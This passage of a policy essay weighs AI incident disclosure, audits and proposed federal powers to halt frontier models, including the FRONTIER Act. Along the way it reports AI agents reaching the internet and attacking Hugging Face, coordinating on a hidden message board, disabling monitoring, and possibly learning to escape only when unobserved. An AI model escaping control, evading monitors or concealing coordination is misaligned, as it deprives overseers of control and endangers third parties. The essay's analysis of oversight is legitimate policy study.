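METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it accepted about $400,000 of free computing for the analysis. But it depends on good relations with AI companies, and its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting anyone in next time. They wrote that this pressure affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report argued that nobody should call such work independent when the company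 can refuse access to the next investigation, and suggested that the law should compel access after serious incidents. The legal proposal seems right, but the criticism seems too harsh, since the report contains a good deal that must have been unwelcome to OpenAI.

#### A way to test for missing incidents

The investigators also needed to know how much of the agents' activity they had been given, and they used a method that would suit an auditor. They randomly sampled 100 messages from the agents' hidden message board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they estimated that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board that week.

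An auditor could do the same with incidents by taking a random sample of serious alerts from a developer's monitoring system and looking for each one in its incident records. If 60 out of 100 appear, the records are roughly 60% complete. If all 100 appear, the true share missing is probably below 3%. This works only if neither the company nor its agents have edited the alert log. By October OpenAI had disclosed that some of its agents could turn monitoring off, so an auditor would also have to check the alert log itself.

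### Regular access and embedded evaluators

Outside reviewers who are brought in only after an attack cannot prevent it. In spring 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR study their most capable internal models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first cross-company assessment of the risks of internal deployment. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that repeating such a review of a whole company is much more promising than assessing one model on the day of its release. Repeated company-wide reviews would also fit the problem better, because the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never going to be released.

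A longer stay can find specific weaknesses. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which Anthropic could then fix. This is among the most direct links recorded in this field between outside scrutiny and safer conduct.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to make such access permanent by accepting embedded third-party evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An embedded evaluator could notice a problem as it happens, while a visitor might have to reconstruct it months later. The value of this access will depend on whether the contract lets evaluators choose their own questions, read raw logs, publish without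 the company's consent and stay on after a critical report. If the developer can end the arrangement whenever it likes, evaluators will constantly feel the same pressure that METR described.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a further proposal that companies systematically log cases of agents misbehaving and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major developers. Auditors could sample cases from a common log, but the law would have to require companies to keep one, because those with the worst records have the least reason to do so.

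### What state offices can check

The Institute for Law & AI argues that California's Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general need specialist expertise to assess the disclosures they receive. An official who doesn't know what to ask will struggle to tell whether a quarterly summary saying that internal risk is low is true.

New York's new office may be better placed to check disclosures because its parent, the Department of Financial Services, already examines banks and insurers. The office could also use its rule-making power to have every developer describe its internal tests in the same format, so that an unusual gap would stand out.

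Anyone can also report a critical safety incident to California. Hugging Face could have done so in July, and so could the researchers who found the German wiki. This gives the state a source that developers don't control, but the incident must still meet the statute's narrow definition. In the version of the Illinois bill that the Senate passed, officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review reports from the public.

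California's first yearly reports, due in January 2027, will probably help outsiders very little. In addition to the summary of incidents, the attorney general must publish a summary of whistleblowers' reports, also anonymised and combined. There are so few frontier developers that removing a company's name may not hide its identity, so officials might have to remove the details as well. A bare count would still be of some use. If California counted two incidents in a year when developers had announced ten that seemed to qualify, legislators would have good reason to ask about the other eight.

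### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. As written, the accord goes further than SB 53, which requires no auditor, and it would begin before the Illinois audits do.

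But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it directly. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, but that alone wouldn't give the person the right to read a company's logs. State law might allow some enforcement. If a signatory announced that an auditor had approved its controls when no audit had taken place, an attorney general could treat the announcement as a false statement. A company that did nothing and made no such claim would be much harder to sue.

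### What researchers have measured

In 2023, major AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on matters such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

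A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protected its weights. The company may still have protected them, and it may have good reasons not to describe its security measures. The scores show how little outsiders can confirm, which is a serious result in itself, but they can't distinguish a company that broke its promise from one that kept it without saying so publicly.

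The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a similar limit. For the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they publish, from the sources of their training data to how people use their models. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, because the researchers made some questions harder and added companies they had not scored before. Developers were particularly secretive about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release, little of which SB 53 requires them to publish.

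Both studies score developers mainly on whether they publish information. A developer could raise its score by publishing a confident account of its safeguards, and the researchers would have no way to discover that the safeguards had failed. The scores are therefore better at detecting missing disclosures than false ones.

Charnock and colleagues did not score anyone, but worked out what a useful report on internal deployment would contain. SB 53 doesn't specify what developers' summaries of internal risk must say about the models. The paper suggests four priorities:

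- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors for, and what it will do if it sees them;
- how the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones;
- which safeguards apply to internal models;
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

They recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. The fourth item is especially good because its answer is a number that an auditor could test by picking recent changes at random and asking who reviewed them.

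Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders without access to the models and the systems around them may be unable to confirm such a report, and that a developer could understate its risks. But they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because a written record can be used against them if their claims later prove false. This argument is more persuasive for a public framework than for a confidential summary. A written record deters a company only if the company expects somebody to check it against the facts, and at present the people best able to check either work for the company or need its permission to get access.

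## What would a power to block deployment add?

A power to block deployment would let officials or a court stop a dangerous model before it hurts anyone, which neither a disclosure duty nor a claim for damages can do. It would help most against disasters too large for a developer to pay for. But a power limited to public releases would not have covered the Hugging Face attack or Anthropic's break-ins, because both happened during tests. Congress is considering several proposals for a federal power to block deployment, and at least three of them would also override state disclosure laws.

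### Shavell's comparison of lawsuits and regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Steven Shavell, 1984) asks when society should regulate a risky activity in advance and when it should let victims sue afterwards. It compares the two on who knows more about the risk, whether the party causing the harm can pay for it, whether that party can escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

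Liability works well when companies understand a risk better than officials do, because it leaves companies to choose their own precautions. A frontier developer usually knows far more about its model than any official. But governments have classified knowledge about weapons, and they could compare incidents across companies. Developers also don't always know what their own models are doing. OpenAI's managers, for example, resumed testing in July 2026 without knowing how much the company's agents had been communicating.

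Regulation looks better when a company can't pay for the harm it might cause. A developer's expected liability is roughly:

expected liability = *p* × *s* × (*H* or *A*, whichever is smaller)

Here *p* is the chance of a disaster, *s* the chance that victims sue and win, *H* the harm and *A* the most the developer can pay. Suppose a $1 trillion disaster has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and a safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent an expected $50 million of harm a year. If the developer can pay at most $130 billion and there is a 50% chance that victims sue and win, the safeguard would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $3.25 million a year. A developer that considered only lawsuits would therefore refuse to spend $20 million a year on it.

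Companies may also escape a lawsuit if the harm is hard to trace, affects many people slightly or appears years later. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell at first whose model had attacked it. If a terrorist used three companies' models and kept no records, victims might never find out which company to sue.

Liability often costs less to run than regulation, because courts act only after someone is hurt, whereas a regulator has to inspect safe companies as well as dangerous ones. But there are very few frontier developers to inspect. An agency that cost $200 million a year would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 5,000.

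Shavell's comparison of regulation and liability favours regulating catastrophic AI risk in advance, mainly because no developer could pay for the worst outcomes. The government could do this without a veto by requiring particular safeguards and fining any developer that lacked them, whether or not anyone was hurt. A veto becomes useful when a developer would rather pay the fine than add the safeguards, or when the danger is too imminent to wait for a fine. Shavell also thought that regulation and liability often work best together. Liability would still be useful after a regulator approved a model, because the regulator would not have thought of every precaution.

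### The case for a veto

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and no later order can recover every copy. Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and spread quickly after release. They discussed licensing as one way to make developers meet safety standards before release.

Courts also act slowly. That matters less if they can still compensate the victims, but money won't help people who have already died.

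A disclosure duty lets a developer publish an alarming test result and release the model anyway. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a safety review before widespread deployment, like the one the Food and Drug Administration conducts for medicines. Sam Altman told the same hearing that he would create an agency to license the most capable models and revoke their licences. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has since called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

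A veto could also help a cautious developer such as Anthropic, which blamed competition when it dropped its promise to pause. If an official held every company to the same standard, no company would lose customers to a less careful rival for meeting it.

### The case against a veto

The regulator might not know enough to use the power well. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell give several reasons why FDA-style approval might fit AI badly. Officials would struggle to define the product they were approving, because a developer can keep changing a model and customers can connect it to new tools, whereas a medicine has a fixed formula and an intended use. Nobody knows how to put reliable probabilities on the harms either.

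A veto can also delay products that would have done good. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that new medicines worked before selling them. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1973 that patients had lost more by missing useful medicines than they had gained by avoiding useless ones. Other researchers have disputed his estimate, but he identified a real bias, because the public can usually see when a regulator approves something harmful, while the people who would have benefited from a blocked product rarely know about it. By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind about licensing and told senators that requiring government approval for powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

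Another worry is that AI companies could capture the regulator. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Neel Guha and colleagues warned in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that licensing AI could similarly protect established companies from newcomers. Politicians can also misuse a veto to threaten companies that displease them. The main House bill would give the power to halt a model to the commerce secretary, a political appointee. In November 2026 House Democrats were investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to Secretary Howard Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions on chip exports, according to Lau and colleagues. The investigation doesn't prove wrongdoing, but it shows why people may distrust giving one official that much power.

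Opponents also point to foreign competition. At the 2025 hearing, Senator Ted Cruz argued that the United States would beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening American developers with European-style rules. This objection is stronger against a long queue for licences than against a short emergency halt, which would apply to few models. By September 2026, Cruz was negotiating a bill that would include a power to block deployment.

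Approval may reassure people more than it should. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu made this argument about weak audits in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), and official approval based on a weak audit would have the same problem with more authority behind it. The Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 Max after leaving much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes then killed 346 people. The agency used its power to ground the aircraft only after the second crash.

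Mistaken approval can also prevent victims from suing. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter barred an injured patient from suing under state law, because the federal statute on medical devices overrode state safety requirements. A federal AI law with a similar clause would leave victims worse off whenever the regulator approved a dangerous model by mistake. Congress can avoid this by stating explicitly that approval is no defence to a claim for damages.

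These objections mostly apply to requiring approval for every model. An emergency power to halt a model would cause less delay and give less false reassurance, because officials would not be vouching for the models they did not halt. Officials would still have to recognise an emergency.

### Would a veto have reached the incidents of 2026?

Blocking a public release would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI could have run the same test without selling any of the models involved. The same is true of Anthropic's three break-ins.

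A licensing system might lead to more incidents like these. Before approving a model, a regulator would want to know how well the model could hack with its safety filters switched off. OpenAI was running that kind of test when its agents attacked Hugging Face. If the government required such tests, it would also need rules on how developers contain them.

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its deployment, but only after finding that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending one. The bill's thresholds, 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, are almost the same as those in SB 53.

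If the bill had been law in late May 2026, when an OpenAI team noticed that its agents had reached the internet, that discovery would hardly have persuaded a commerce secretary that 50 deaths were impending. The case for an order would have been stronger after the attack in July, but by the time officials could have assessed it, OpenAI had shut down the research model.

The bill's reporting duty would have been more useful. It covers loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt, whereas that part of California's law applies only if someone is hurt and so did not cover the Hugging Face attack. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, points out the mismatch between a reporting duty that applies without harm and an emergency power reserved for catastrophes.

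The bill also offers an intermediate tool that would have suited the situation in May much better than a halt. After a critical safety incident, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security could order a developer to undergo an outside assessment without having to find that a catastrophe was near. This power applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, but OpenAI would almost certainly qualify.

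### How the federal proposals would halt a model

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, adds that companies could challenge a decision in federal court and that negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. The negotiators had not published the bill's text.

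Anthropic has drafted its own AI safety bill and shared it with members of Congress. The draft would let the Commerce Department halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, DC, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The danger would have to be foreseeable and near-term, exceed thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

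| Proposal | What would trigger a halt | Who would order it | What it could halt | State laws it would override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | A finding that a model is unsafe, by a test not yet published | The government | Release | State AI laws, to an unsettled extent |
| Anthropic's draft | A near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release or use | Some laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
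| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | A present or impending risk on a similar scale | The commerce secretary | Development, deployment or internal use | Laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting |

Anthropic has an obvious interest in requiring a judge to rule before a halt, since a Commerce Department letter halted deployment of its newest model for about 18 days in June. Its proposal would make the government present its evidence first. That needn't take long, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. But the judge would have to assess technical evidence quickly, perhaps with only the department and the developer to explain it.

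The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary order a provisional halt before a hearing, based on a preliminary determination. The secretary would normally first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the order could take effect at once if the danger were too imminent for that. It would last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the department would have 30 days to decide and would bear the burden of justifying the order.

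A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but until one was issued, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. An unjustified suspension as long as Anthropic's in June could therefore end before any judge considered whether the evidence supported it.

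The secretary would also have to say what, if anything, the developer could do to end the danger. For instance, an order might ban a model's use only while it lacked a particular security measure. This makes the power more flexible than a choice between allowing and blocking release, and in practice many orders might work as instructions to fix a problem.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists a maximum civil penalty of $10 million per violation per day for defying an order. A company with $40 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $110 million a day, so it might be able to afford defiance. The threat of prison is more persuasive, because anyone who wilfully broke an order could face up to ten years. A court would also have to order compliance without requiring the usual proof of irreparable harm.

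Oddly, the bill requires the secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones. Customers would notice if a popular model disappeared, but the public would not notice a 45-day halt to an internal model. The secretary would have to tell congressional committees about a provisional order within three days, which offers some protection against misuse.

The act would also bar the federal government, including the president, from imposing any other restriction on the ground that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This seems intended to prevent improvised orders like the one against Fable 5. It might fail, because an administration could cite another ground, such as espionage.

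Other members want broader powers. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm. But *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) says the power would apply when systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. If the second description is right, the department couldn't use the power to prevent a first catastrophe.

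The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go further by forbidding the release of superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. No official would need to find that a particular model was dangerous, which avoids the problem of proving an emergency. But the bill would also stop much development that might have been safe.

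### What would happen to state disclosure laws

The FRONTIER Act would not let states "adopt or enforce" laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. Overriding state law with federal law in this way is called preemption. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the clause's targets. California might argue that SB 53 is not a "new" obligation because it was already in force, but the sponsors clearly meant to include it.

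California would be exchanging a weaker law for a stronger one in several respects. The federal bill has a broader list of reportable incidents and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The under secretary would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which addresses the incentive SB 53 gives developers to promise less. Very large developers would need a licensed outside body to judge whether their safety measures were adequate, while other large developers would need only an audit of whether they followed their own framework. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains this distinction. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce these duties.

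The sponsors want one national standard, and *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, says the bill would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, has estimated that overriding state AI laws generally would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers far more than the three frontier-model laws, which are so similar that developers can probably satisfy them with much the same documents.

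Critics fear that states could not respond if the federal rules proved inadequate. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said an earlier draft turned the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall as written because it would have overridden so much state law. In June, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing its three-year preemption. The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower but has no expiry date.

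Timing is another weakness. Developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks, but the clause overriding state law has no such delay. California could therefore lose the power to enforce its framework duty months before a federal one replaced it. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready.

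The bill preserves state laws of general application, so California could probably continue its case against OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law. Basing such a case on a breach of SB 53 would be harder. The bill's list of overridden subjects doesn't mention whistleblowers, so SB 53's protection for them would probably survive.

The Trump administration has also opposed state disclosure laws. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill requiring public safety plans and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate. The bill gave no one the power to block a model, so limiting a law to disclosure does not guarantee that it will be easier to pass.

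### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They take control in January, but President Trump can veto their bills. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Most bills also need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats need some Republican support even for a bill that Trump would sign.

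None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. The Senate talks had stalled before the election. Cruz said that any committee vote on a bill would have to wait for the "lame duck", the period before the new Congress begins (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the current Congress ends without passing the bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

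On 19 November, Trahan proposed that the federal rules override only less protective state laws. Her changes would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to them by the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law is more protective. A state might require faster incident reports than the federal government but for fewer types of incidents, and a court would then have to compare the two.

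On the same day as Trahan's proposal, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced a separate plan from two Democrats and a Republican. It is still an outline, not a bill.

The politics of preemption have shifted in the states' favour, and members of both parties support a power to block deployment. It is less clear whether Republicans who accepted that power in exchange for a single national standard would still vote for it without one.

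### Why a veto needs disclosure

A veto is worth having if officials can tell dangerous models from safe ones reasonably well. Let *π* be the chance that a model would cause a catastrophe if released, *d* the chance that officials would block such a model, and *L* the loss it would cause. Let *f* be the chance that they would wrongly block a safe model, and *D* the cost of doing so. Ignoring the cost of running the agency, the veto does more good than harm if:

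*π* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *π*) × *f* × *D*

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and officials with the power to block deployment would stop 80% of the models that would cause one. They would also block 10% of safe models, each time at a cost of $5 billion, so wrongful halts would cost about $500 million per model reviewed. If one model in 1,000 would cause a catastrophe, the veto would be worthwhile because it would prevent an expected $800 million of loss per model reviewed. If only one in 10,000 would, the expected loss prevented would fall to $80 million, less than the cost of wrongful halts.

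If better information reduces wrongful halts from 10% to 1%, their average cost falls to about $50 million, and the veto is worthwhile even for the rarer danger. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how much a veto depends on test results, incident reports and access to the company's records. Without this information, officials must either block too many models or wait until the danger is obvious.

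Regulators with the power to block deployment would also need evidence to defend their decisions in court. Under the FRONTIER Act, a commerce secretary who halted a model would have to set out the facts in writing before making the order final, and a judge could set the order aside as arbitrary. To help supply that evidence, the bill would require a licensed assessor who found that a very large developer's model posed an imminent catastrophic risk to refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours.

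But a veto also makes disclosure riskier for the developer. If reporting an escape might lead officials to halt a valuable model, its managers have more reason to call the escape something else. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a related danger in training. A developer under pressure to report fewer escapes might produce a model that no longer tries to escape or one that tries only when nobody is watching, and the reports would look the same either way. Congress could reduce mislabeling by giving assessors access to raw logs and by treating prompt reporting as a reason for a narrower order. Detecting a model that hides its escape attempts would need better tests.

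Disclosure can also persuade legislators that they need a veto. On 21 July, OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, and Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days later. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) linked the two events. No law had required OpenAI's admission, and a company may be slower to make its next admission if it expects another bill to follow.
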